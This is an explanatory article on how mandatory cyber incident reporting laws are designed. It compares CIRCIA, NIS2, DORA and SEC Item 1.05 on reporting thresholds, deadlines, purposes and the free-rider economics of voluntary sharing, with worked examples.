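# How to design mandatory incident reporting: thresholds, deadlines, protections and feedback, from cybersecurity to frontier AI

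## What is mandatory cyber incident reporting, and what is it for?

Mandatory cyber incident reporting laws require certain organisations, called covered entities, to tell a public authority, or in some cases the public, when a serious attack or failure hits their computer systems. The incident may be an intrusion by a foreign intelligence service, a ransomware attack (criminals encrypt or steal a victim's data and demand payment) or, under some laws, a technical breakdown with no attacker involved. The United States, the European Union and India all have such rules, and California, New York and Illinois have written similar ones for companies that train the most powerful AI models.

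Mandatory incident reporting differs from data breach notification and threat information sharing, and Miller (2021), in industry testimony to a US House committee, warned lawmakers against confusing it with either. Data breach notification also follows an incident, but it concerns personal or other sensitive data and is meant to protect privacy. According to DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023), American state breach notification laws let consumers know about a breach so that they can guard against identity theft. Threat information sharing is the exchange of data about attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave, and an organisation can take part without having suffered an incident. A hospital that loses patient records to ransomware may have to report the incident to a cybersecurity agency and notify its patients, and it may also choose to share the attacker's IP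 addresses with other hospitals.

### One report, from detection to use

Suppose a water utility in the United States finds its servers encrypted and a ransom note on its screens. The main federal law for such a case is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), under which reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CIRCIA's detailed rules are not yet final, but its outline is clear enough to follow what the utility would do. The example involves most of the choices that any reporting law must settle.

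The utility's lawyers first check whether the law covers it. CIRCIA applies within 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including water, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* gives an estimate of 316,000 covered entities under CISA's proposed rule. *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists hospitals, banks, airlines and telecoms carriers, as well as software companies with business clients in those sectors. The firm expects the rules to cover many companies that never saw themselves as critical infrastructure. A law can exclude smaller organisations. The Cyber Threat Alliance and Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2022), written by a group of security companies and non-profits as advice to CISA, suggested covering only organisations with more than 50 employees, more than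 1,000 customers or more than $5 million in revenue. Meeting any one of the three would be enough, so a utility with a dozen staff that supplies 1,200 households would still have to report.

The trigger, or reporting threshold, determines whether an incident is serious enough to report. This is easy to judge when a utility finds its servers encrypted, but after an unfamiliar login on a pump controller with no visible damage, the utility may need days of investigation to understand what happened. Congress left it to CISA to define a reportable incident by rule.

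Once the utility reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred, CIRCIA gives it 72 hours to report it. The statute itself sets this deadline, along with a 24-hour deadline for reporting a ransom payment, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). Starting the 72 hours at reasonable belief gives organisations more time to investigate than starting them at the first alarm.

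CISA's proposal would require the utility's report to include technical details of the affected systems and networks, a description of the unauthorised access, and dates and timelines, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The utility will have little of this information on the first day. The 2022 framework therefore proposed a form in three parts: general questions that a non-expert can answer, further questions that depend on the type of incident, and a technical part for organisations with the specialists to complete it. The utility also should not send the report from a network that the attacker may still be reading, so the framework would let a forensic investigator, or the information-sharing centre that many industries run for their members, file on the victim's behalf.

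CISA first owes the utility an acknowledgement. The Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology also wanted the agency to tell reporting organizations what might not follow, such as a law enforcement investigation, because a mismatch between expectations and the response could make the whole requirement look like a failure. Policymakers must also set rules for access and permitted use. Access rules determine which other agencies may see the report and whether a journalist or a competitor can obtain it. Permitted use may worry the utility more, because the official who reads about a weak password today might be on the opposing side of an enforcement case next year.

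Analysts then compare the report with others. An attack on one utility may look isolated, but if four utilities have the same brand of remote-access software compromised in one week, they are probably victims of a campaign. Such comparisons depend on a common vocabulary. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes CISA's new web form of November 2026, which includes questions about whether malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider played a part. The form also records the attacker's observed behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. CISA expects the better data to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents.

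If the analysis produces something useful, CISA may warn other utilities, offer help to this one or add the case to its statistics. Meanwhile, the utility may learn that the attacker got in through a contractor's laptop, or stole more data than anyone thought, and file supplemental reports that correct the first. The framework suggested a final report no later than six months after the incident is over. Lawmakers must also decide what feedback the utility receives in return for reporting, and what penalty applies to an organisation that conceals an incident or never files.

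### The purposes

A government can want such reports for several reasons, which call for different facts and have different people waiting at the other end.

The most immediate purpose is to help the victim. NACD, an association of US company directors, offers its members a guide to reporting to the FBI. The guide describes agents who know the patterns of malicious activity working with a company's security staff to identify and stop the threat. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center also has a team that helps to freeze stolen money. But the guide describes only what the FBI may be able to do, so a utility that reports an incident might not get the help it expects.

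The purpose CISA stresses is warning other organizations. Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, said in November that "one organization's detection is another's protection." A useful warning describes the attacker's methods, the flaw they exploited and the technical traces to look for. It seldom needs the victim's name, so an agency can often remove identities before passing the information on.

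When incident reports are used for statistics, consistency matters much more than speed. A CISA white paper on what a shared repository of incidents should hold lists the type of incident, its severity, the timeline, the attacker's apparent goal and whether the victim was using a recognised framework for managing cyber risk. The last item doesn't help with the emergency, but someone may later want to know whether organisations that follow such frameworks suffer less from incidents. The repository can only be used to find out if thousands of reporters have recorded this information in the same way. The 2022 framework also aims to estimate the total harm that incidents do to organisations, individuals and society.

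Reports meant to protect investors need different information. Shareholders need to know whether the company has lost revenue, customers or secrets, rather than which internet addresses were malicious. These reports must also be public, or at least reach all investors at once. When the US securities regulator proposed public filings, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said they would also help anyone studying cybersecurity. Other commenters feared for national security, because a company that discloses an unresolved incident may attract more attackers.

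Supervision means that a regulator uses reports to judge how well the firms in its charge manage risk. DFRLab classes most existing US federal requirements as supervisory. A supervisor needs to know the cause of the incident and the state of the firm's controls, and a firm has reason to word both carefully. In *Four clocks, one incident*, an analysis of the EU's overlapping duties, Chatzitheodorou warns that the first filing may become the official factual record against which authorities measure every later notification and explanation. A lawyer who heeds that warning will remove every guess, although a good guess on the first evening would help an analyst who is trying to warn other companies.

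Finally, law enforcement needs evidence that leads to a person or to money, such as ransom notes, email headers, bank account numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Some of this evidence can also help the victim recover money if the police reach the bank in time.

### Healey's argument: start from the decision

The reporting deadline and the questions on the form should depend on which of these purposes the law is meant to serve. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey (2026) argues that governments have yet to work this out. The essay cites the US federal government's own count of 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reports. Of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, three accept another agency's form. In Healey's view, efforts to merge these requirements will fail until governments understand what information they need, which means asking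 what actions and decisions a report is supposed to lead to.

The appendix to the sample form from the Cyber Threat Alliance and Institute for Security and Technology gives a reason for each field. For business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and has a payment sent to the wrong account, the form has a field for the recipient's bank details so that the government can work with the bank to halt the transfer. It also has a field for the amount the fraudster requested, which is used for trend analysis. The bank details are useful for halting the transfer for only hours or perhaps days, so a 72-hour deadline may already be too long. Nobody will act on the amount until an analyst compiles the year's figures. By Healey's logic, only the bank details belong in an urgent notice.

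The other purposes also require different information at different times, so a single deadline for one complete report would serve none of them well. An agency deciding whether to alert every water utility in the country needs the exploited flaw and the technical traces within a day or so, even if much of the report is provisional. A supervisor deciding whether to inspect a bank's controls needs a reliable account of the cause, which the bank may not have for weeks. An investor deciding whether to sell needs the likely financial effect as soon as the company can estimate it.

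Congress set CIRCIA's deadlines first, writing the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting limits into the statute in March 2022. In November of that year, the framework was still advising CISA to specify how it intended to use the reports, because different purposes require different levels of detail. CISA could still choose what to ask by then, but it could no longer set the deadlines.

Healey's test has limits. A report on one incident usually serves several purposes, so applying the test strictly would give the victim several deadlines and perhaps several forms, and Healey's complaint is that there are already too many forms. Staged reporting, in which a short early notice precedes fuller reports at set times, partly solves this. It is also hard to tie every field to a decision in advance, because CISA hopes to find links between incidents that look unrelated and cannot know which details will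 reveal them. The test seems most useful as a filter on the first notice, because an organisation in the middle of an attack should not have to look for facts that no one will act on that week.

### Four laws

Four laws recur in any discussion of these choices, and they differ in what they are for.

CIRCIA is the broad American cyber incident reporting law for critical infrastructure. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, its main aim is to give the federal government a better view of the threats to that infrastructure.

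NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive on the cybersecurity of what it calls essential and important entities, in sectors such as energy, transport and health. As a directive, it takes effect through member states' national laws, and entities report incidents to a national authority or incident response team. It often applies alongside other duties. Chatzitheodorou notes that since September 2026, one incident in healthcare or medical technology may trigger reporting deadlines under four EU laws, including NIS2.

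The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a regulation, so it binds firms directly. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major IT incidents to their financial supervisor.

SEC Item 1.05, a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents in a public filing. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

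| Law | Who receives the report | Main purpose | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | CISA | A national view of threats; warning and response | No |
| NIS2 | National authority or incident response team | Response and supervision | Not as a rule |
| DORA | Financial supervisor | Supervision of financial firms | Not as a rule |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Investors, through a filing with the SEC | Investor protection | Yes |

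CIRCIA is the only one of them whose reporting duty has not yet begun. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule, and sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, when Mascellino reported on it. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft final text is not public and that no one outside government can tell how far CISA has changed its proposal. The estimate of 316,000 covered entities and the proposed contents of a report are therefore based on the 2024 proposal, and either may change. Until the final rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so the water utility with the ransom note on its screens would be reporting voluntarily.

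## Why did voluntary sharing give way to legal duties?

For more than two decades, the US government relied on most critical infrastructure companies to report attacks voluntarily. Some industries had their own reporting duties, but the government generally expected companies to tell it and each other about attacks because doing so would make everyone safer. Most victims kept quiet despite this shared benefit.

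### The free-rider problem

A company that shares what it learned from an attack pays for staff time and lawyers, and risks embarrassment. Much of the benefit goes to other companies, which can block the same attack without having suffered it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models the consequences for two firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. A firm's spending lowers its own risk of a breach and, if it shares what it learns, the other firm's risk too.

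Suppose a breach would cost either firm $100,000. One formula in the paper gives the chance of a breach as 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending and y is the part of the other firm's spending whose results it receives, both in thousands of dollars. A firm on its own does best to spend $9,000. Its chance of a breach is then 10%, so its expected loss is $10,000 and its total cost is $19,000. If both firms share everything, each does best to spend only about $3,600. The chance of a breach then falls below 5%, and each firm's total cost falls to about $8,300.

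If one firm shares while the other stays silent, the sharer receives nothing, so it still spends $9,000 and its total is still $19,000. The silent firm benefits from all of that spending, adds about $2,200 of its own and has a total of about $5,300. Sharing costs nothing in this model, but the second firm still does better by staying silent, because sharing would let its partner cut back on security and leave the partner with less to offer in return.

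Real sharing does cost something. If lawyers and staff time add $1,000, each firm faces these totals:

| | The other firm shares | The other firm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | $9,300 | $20,000 |
| This firm stays silent | $5,300 | $19,000 |

Staying silent is cheaper for each firm, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay silent and pay $19,000 each, although they would pay only $9,300 each if both shared. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without some added incentive, the only stable outcome is no sharing.

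A legal duty adds that incentive by penalizing firms that stay silent. When its partner shares, a firm saves $4,000 by staying silent, so the expected penalty must exceed $4,000. If the authorities catch one silent firm in five, the fine must exceed $20,000.

Even a perfectly enforced duty to share would leave firms spending too little on security. Two firms that had to share would each spend $3,600, but if each spent $4,800, each firm's total cost, before the cost of sharing, would fall from $8,300 to about $7,800. Neither has a reason to spend the extra $1,200, because part of the benefit goes to the other. The paper's remedy is to charge each firm for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return, which would require someone to know every firm's losses and risks.

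The model also leaves out the government. In the model, firms share information directly with each other, but under a reporting law they send it to an agency first, and other companies benefit only if the agency passes some of it on.

### The sharing centres

The voluntary system dates from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), in which President Clinton aimed to protect the country's critical infrastructure within five years. He preferred owners and operators to take part voluntarily and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market" to protect Americans' health, safety or well-being. The directive also told officials to encourage industry to create a centre to gather information about attacks, remove sensitive details and pass it on.

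Industries responded by setting up their own information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). In early 2000, an existing coordination centre took on this role for the telecommunications industry, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications. Others followed in electricity, water, oil and gas, and information technology.

Companies joined these centres more readily than they reported incidents to them. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003), by Congress's audit office (GAO), examined five centres, whose own estimates of industry participation ranged from 60–70% to 90%. But in a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% said it notified no one. This roughly fits the free-rider argument, since members can read the warnings without contributing any.

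Three of the five centres made past incident data available to industry partners who needed it, but only one gave the data to federal agencies. Centres told GAO that companies feared that the government would have to release their reports under the Freedom of Information Act and that sharing within an industry might break antitrust law.

According to the same report, the director of the CERT Centers, which collected incident reports at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that as many as 80% of incidents went unreported. The director said this was because some organisations did not notice the intrusion and others were reluctant to report it. Laws can reduce that reluctance, and Congress first tried to do so by making sharing safer.

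### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 had already restricted the disclosure of infrastructure information that companies volunteered to the new Department of Homeland Security. The 2015 information-sharing act went much further. It shields companies that share threat information under the act, with the government or each other, from antitrust liability and other lawsuits over the sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies must first remove personal information, and what they share is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. The act also limits the government's use of the information for regulatory enforcement, and sharing material does not waive legal privilege over it, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) explains.

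These protections reduce the cost of sharing, which is $1,000 in the example above, but they don't remove the rest of the incentive to stay silent. Even if sharing were free, a firm whose partner shares would pay $8,300 if it also shared and $5,300 if it stayed silent.

Congress gave the act an expiry date because of concerns about the powers in it, according to Lawfare (2025). The act has since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress ended each lapse with a short extension. A third extension, in a stopgap funding bill in September, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

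A longer renewal has support in both parties. In November, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only with an amendment that stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

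The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter, and so far the effect looks small. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that sharing had not changed much without a long-term law, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers from starting. Thirty-five business groups argued in a letter to Congress that fast sharing depends on legal certainty, but they have an interest in keeping the protections. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the act, so a permanent expiry could have a larger effect than a six-week gap.

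### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

By 2020, companies had sharing centres and strong legal protection, but what the government learned still depended on which ones chose to share information. Two attacks within six months made this hard for Congress to accept.

In the first, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the Texas company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government had not noticed the campaign and learned of it in December 2020 because FireEye, a security company, found intruders in its own network, traced them to Orion and disclosed the attack publicly. No general law required FireEye to tell the government, and a more cautious company might have removed the intruders without telling anyone. At a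 Senate hearing in February 2021, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a legal duty on companies to notify the government of such attacks.

The second attack, in May 2021, affected the public directly. Ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carries about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, and petrol stations ran dry. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It promptly reported the attack to the FBI, which later recovered part of the money. But Brandon Wales, then the acting head of CISA, told senators that the company had not contacted his agency, which would have to warn other pipeline operators, and that the FBI had brought it in. Before the end of May, the Transportation Security Administration, which regulates pipeline security, ordered operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours.

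Congress took longer to act. Lawmakers introduced several reporting bills in 2021, including a Senate bill with a 24-hour deadline, which the SolarWinds hack had prompted. An attempt to attach a reporting duty to that year's defence bill failed. CIRCIA passed in March 2022, weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of cyberattacks on American infrastructure. In Clinton's terms, Congress had decided that the market had failed. The Congressional Research Service calls the law a substantive change in how the government collects cybersecurity data, from inviting companies to submit information to requiring them to.

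### The view from inside Hive

The best measurement of how many attacks governments were not hearing about came only after CIRCIA passed. Police seldom know how many victims never contact them, but the FBI was able to find out for Hive, a ransomware group that extorted more than $100 million. FBI agents secretly gained access to Hive's control panel in July 2022 and used it for seven months to identify victims and copy the keys that would unlock their data. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said at a press conference that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023).

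Victims who did not report could have lost a lot of money. The FBI offered decryption keys to more than 1,300 victims, which by its estimate prevented at least $130 million in ransom payments. One Texas school district avoided a $5 million ransom. The agents found many victims who had not come forward, but Wray warned that this is not always possible. Victims could not have known that the FBI had the keys, because the operation depended on secrecy, so a hospital deciding whether to call would have expected much less help than the FBI could give.

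Wray's figure is similar to the CERT director's estimate from two decades earlier, but it is stronger evidence that victims were reluctant to report. The older estimate included organisations that never noticed an intrusion, whereas ransomware victims know they have been attacked because they see a ransom note. The figure covers only one criminal group, whose victims were in more than 80 countries, according to the Justice Department, so it is not a reporting rate for American infrastructure. However, CBS News reports that the pattern was consistent across multiple operations.

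The Democratic majority of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, led by Gary Peters, had reached a similar conclusion in a report included in *Rising Threats* (2022), the record of a hearing on ransom payments. The report's main finding was that the government lacked comprehensive data on ransomware attacks and ransom payments, and that its existing data was scattered across several agencies. Officials therefore could not tell how large the problem was or whether their measures against it were working. The report urged the administration to implement CIRCIA's reporting duties quickly.

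### What a mandate cannot supply

Defenders of voluntary sharing argue that people are more candid when they choose to talk. An engineer can pass on a hunch to a trusted colleague at another bank the same evening. A lawyer who shares Chatzitheodorou's worry about first reports would probably remove that hunch from a compulsory filing. FireEye showed this kind of candour when it voluntarily published technical details that let others search for the same intruders.

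Small groups can also overcome the free-rider problem without a law. The two-firm example assumes that the firms decide only once, but companies that deal with each other for years can stop helping one that never contributes. The Cyber Threat Alliance makes sharing a condition of membership. These arrangements work best when members know each other and can see who contributes, which is hard to achieve among hundreds of thousands of organisations. Gordon and colleagues accept that personal relationships produce useful sharing but call it unpredictable and short-lived.

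Voluntary sharing plausibly produces franker reports, but only from the organisations that come forward. Analysts trying to understand a new attack may learn more from a few frank accounts than from many guarded mandatory reports. Mandatory reports are far better for estimating how common ransomware is, because organisations that volunteer information may not resemble those that stay silent.

Mandatory incident reporting also does not replace the sharing that the 2015 act protects. The Congressional Research Service points out that under the act, information can flow continuously and in every direction, and may stop an attack before it succeeds. A company that blocks a suspicious login and warns its competitors within the hour is doing something that CIRCIA does not require but the government still needs.

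A mandate also cannot make an organisation notice an intrusion. The Russian intruders spent months inside networks without the owners' knowledge. If CIRCIA's duties had been in force throughout 2020, those victims would have had nothing to report until FireEye found the malicious code. The law might then have made their reports arrive much sooner, but the discovery would still have depended on one company's investigation of its own network.

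## Should a report be triggered by judgement or by fixed criteria?

Once an organisation notices an intrusion, it must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Some laws leave this to judgement. SEC Item 1.05, for example, requires companies to report incidents they judge to be material. Other laws use bright-line criteria based on facts anyone can check, such as the length of an outage or the number of customers who lost service.

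### Two kinds of error

A threshold can fail by letting serious incidents go unreported or by flooding the agency with reports of minor ones. Suppose that each year the organisations in one sector suffer 1,000 incidents, 50 of them serious, and the agency's analysts have time to study 150 reports. The table compares three invented thresholds, assuming that analysts pick reports at random when they have too many to study.

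| Threshold | Serious incidents reported | Minor incidents reported | Total reports | Serious incidents studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 400 | 448 | about 16 |
| Middle | 42 | 100 | 142 | 42 |
| High | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The low threshold misses only two serious incidents, but analysts have time for only a third of the reports, so they study fewer serious incidents than under either alternative. The high threshold leaves them with spare time. The middle threshold does best in this example, although 70% of its reports concern minor incidents. Minor incidents are so common that reporting even one in ten of them produces more than twice as many reports as the serious incidents do.

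The ranking changes if analysts can sort reports quickly. Suppose a first look takes a tenth as long as a full study. Looking at all 448 reports then takes as long as 45 full studies, which leaves time for about 105. The analysts could study all 48 serious incidents if the first look reliably picked them out. An agency that receives reports in a standard format and has software to sort them can therefore set a lower threshold than one whose staff must read pages of free text.

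A spam filter makes the same two kinds of error, but the recipient controls it. Under a reporting law, the victim of an incident has to decide during the emergency whether it meets the test for reporting, with incomplete facts and often with good reason to hope that it doesn't.

### What makes an incident material

The judgement test comes from two US Supreme Court cases on securities law. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that a company had left out important facts when it asked shareholders to vote on a sale of its assets. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. A lower court had counted any fact that a shareholder *might* consider important. The justices thought this standard would make managers so afraid of lawsuits that they would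 "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information."

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued Basic, a manufacturer that had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was. They had sold their shares before the merger. The Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that stolen records will cost it $300 million. The expected loss is $30 million, which is hard to ignore for a company that earns $100 million a year and negligible for one that earns $20 billion. The Court described weighing the two factors and set no figure above which a risk becomes material, so the expected loss is only a guide.

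Basic had proposed a bright-line rule that merger talks are immaterial until the two companies agree on price and structure. The Court accepted that such a rule is easier to follow but rejected it because, it wrote, any test that always depends on a single fact "must necessarily be overinclusive or underinclusive."

SEC Item 1.05 applies this doctrine to cyber incidents. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. If they decide it is, they then have four business days to disclose it on Form 8-K, the form for important company news. The SEC told companies to consider possible lawsuits and harm to their reputation or customer relationships, as well as immediate costs.

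Some early filers reported incidents they had not found to be material. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers linked to the Russian state had got into company email, although neither had identified a material effect on its business. In May, Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. For immaterial or undecided cases, he suggested Item 8.01, a general heading for other news, so that investors would not mistake a minor incident for a major one.

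Companies largely followed the advice. Many now first disclose an incident under Item 8.01 and file under Item 1.05 only if they later conclude it is material. Investors therefore learn more from an Item 1.05 filing than they did in early 2024. But disclosure under Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no deadline, so investors may hear about an incident early, late or not at all if the company hasn't decided whether it is material.

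The Microsoft intrusion also shows why a test designed for investors would be a poor trigger for reports to CISA. The hackers had stolen emails between Microsoft and federal agencies, and in April 2024 CISA issued an emergency directive telling agencies to find out what they had lost. Yet the theft had little effect on Microsoft's finances.

### Europe's numbers

The European Union went furthest towards fixed criteria in DORA, its law for financial firms. A 2024 regulation made under DORA sets these tests for a major incident:

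| What the firm measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients or transactions affected | More than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value |
| Time | An incident of more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime in services that support critical functions |
| Spread | Two or more member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |
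| Data | Damage or loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients |

An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of the six tests. Clients and transactions form a single test, so exceeding both figures counts only once. A second test is not needed if an intruder has gained access to the firm's systems in a way that may lead to data loss, so a bank can have a major incident without any outage.

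NIS2 relies on judgement. It calls an incident significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. An implementing regulation of October 2024 set numerical thresholds for certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, data centres and online marketplaces. For all of them, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The percentage lowers the threshold for small companies, for which a smaller loss can be serious. A company with a turnover of €4 million, for example, has a threshold of €200,000. The regulation also adds criteria for each kind of business. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if access is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU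 users or over a million of them, whichever is smaller.

Both regulations still require some judgement. A firm must estimate whether costs are likely to exceed €100,000 and whether unauthorised access could cause severe disruption.

### CIRCIA's middle course

CIRCIA falls between these approaches. Under the definition proposed by CISA (2024), an incident is "substantial," and therefore reportable, if it leads to any one of four effects:

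- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier.

The effect must have happened, so a blocked attack does not count. It must also result from something done without lawful authority, which excludes an ordinary technical breakdown.

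Words such as "substantial" and "serious" leave much of the decision to judgement, even though the list looks like a set of fixed criteria. The proposal gives some guidance through examples. Encryption of a core business system would probably be reportable, but a short outage of a public website would probably not be, unless the website is the company's main service, as it is for a webmail provider. CISA sets no threshold in minutes or customers, however, and warns that its examples are not formal rulings.

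Congress wrote minimum requirements into the statute, and CISA could have set a higher threshold. It stayed close to the minimum because it believed that the minimum already excluded routine incidents. Before the proposal, many commenters had asked for a high threshold, partly so that CISA would not get more reports than it could handle. At least one had warned that a narrow definition would give CISA an incomplete picture of the threats.

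CISA expects covered entities to file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, according to CRN's *CISA*. CyberScoop puts this at about 25,000 a year, or one for every 13 covered entities. There would be fewer separate incidents, because the total includes reports of ransom payments and updates to earlier reports.

Eight associations from banking, telecoms and electricity think the estimate is far too low. In a joint letter reproduced in the Bank Policy Institute's *Banks, Telecom and Electric Sectors Call for Changes to CIRCIA* (2024), they told CISA that it "significantly underestimates the volume of reports" it would receive. The letter gives no alternative estimate. It quotes Yvette Clarke, the congresswoman who sponsored the law, as saying that Congress did not mean to subject "everyone or every incident to reporting."

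Industry made the same complaint two years later. In February 2026, CISA announced town halls and asked for examples of incidents that should not count as substantial, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. About 1,200 people from critical infrastructure attended the meetings in June. They wanted fewer covered companies, fewer reportable incidents and shorter reports, according to CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA*. Grant MacIntyre of the Auto Care Association said that "the rule includes too many companies." Tim Pospisil, chief security officer of Nebraska Public Power District, feared having to report "every time some foreign entity tickles our firewall."

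The proposal would not require that. It lists routine scanning and blocked phishing emails among events that typically would not qualify. Pospisil's remark is better evidence that the definition is hard to read than that it is too broad.

A stronger objection is that the proposal covers incidents in unimportant systems. Covington points out that any incident with one of the four effects counts, even if the affected system has nothing to do with critical infrastructure. Several speakers expected this to swamp CISA with reports of little value. CISA replies that an attack on a minor system can have serious effects, and that its approach spares companies from deciding in advance which systems are critical. But a serious impact on safety or resilience, the second effect on the list, is much closer to what Congress was worried about than a ransomware attack on a car-parts supplier's invoicing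 system.

Whether 70 reports a day are too many depends mostly on how well CISA can sort them. The structured web form it introduced in November should help, but the agency's staff has shrunk, and CyberScoop blames massive personnel cuts for part of the rule's delay.

At the town halls, CISA often answered calls for a narrower rule by asking for specific wording and objective criteria, according to Covington, which takes this as a sign that the final definition may be clearer. An industry source told CyberScoop that the agency might start with a smaller, simpler rule and build on it later.

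### A payments company on a Friday evening

Suppose that at 19:00 on a Friday, engineers at a payments company find ransomware on the servers that approve card payments. The company's shares trade in New York, and its European business has an EU licence and 600,000 clients in six countries. The engineers shut down a second data centre to stop the ransomware from spreading, and restore service at 23:30. During the outage, about 90,000 clients across all six countries could not take payments. Nobody knows yet whether the attackers stole any data.

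Under DORA, the incident counts as major that evening, before anyone knows who the attackers are. An intruder has broken into systems that support a licensed financial service, which is enough if the intrusion may lead to data loss. If the company's lawyers dispute that, the incident still qualifies because the outage affects several member states from the start, passes the two-hour limit at 21:00 and reaches 15% of clients.

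The NIS2 regulation does not apply to the payments business, because DORA's reporting rules replace NIS2's for the financial firms DORA covers. But suppose the company also has a subsidiary that rents cloud software to European shops, and the same attack takes that software completely offline at 19:00. The outage becomes a significant incident for the subsidiary once it has lasted more than 30 minutes.

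Under CIRCIA's proposed rule, the company would also have a reportable incident on Friday if it is a covered entity. The ransomware has encrypted a core business system, which is one of CISA's examples of a reportable incident. The shutdown of the second data centre counts too, even though the company's own engineers ordered it, because they would not have done so without the attack. The company does not need to confirm the cause first, since a reasonable belief is enough.

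Securities law is harder to apply. On Friday night, the finance director estimates lost fees and repairs at $4 million, which is small for a company that earns $150 million a year. The larger risk is stolen card data. If the company puts the chance of theft at 10% and the cost at $200 million, the expected loss is $20 million. On Tuesday, investigators find that the attackers copied a customer database, which raises the probability to 90% and the expected loss to $180 million. The directors could reasonably wait on Friday, but once they know about the copied database, they would find it very difficult to defend waiting.

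In June 2024, SEC staff advised that a company must still assess whether an attack was material even if it has paid the ransom, recovered its data and claimed the money back from an insurer.

| Rule | Fact that decides the matter | When the company knows it |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Malicious access to a critical service, or two numeric tests | Friday evening |
| NIS2 regulation (cloud subsidiary) | More than 30 minutes completely offline | Friday, just after 19:30 |
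| CIRCIA, as proposed | A core system encrypted | Friday evening |
| SEC Item 1.05 | The likely effect of any data theft on the company | Possibly Tuesday |

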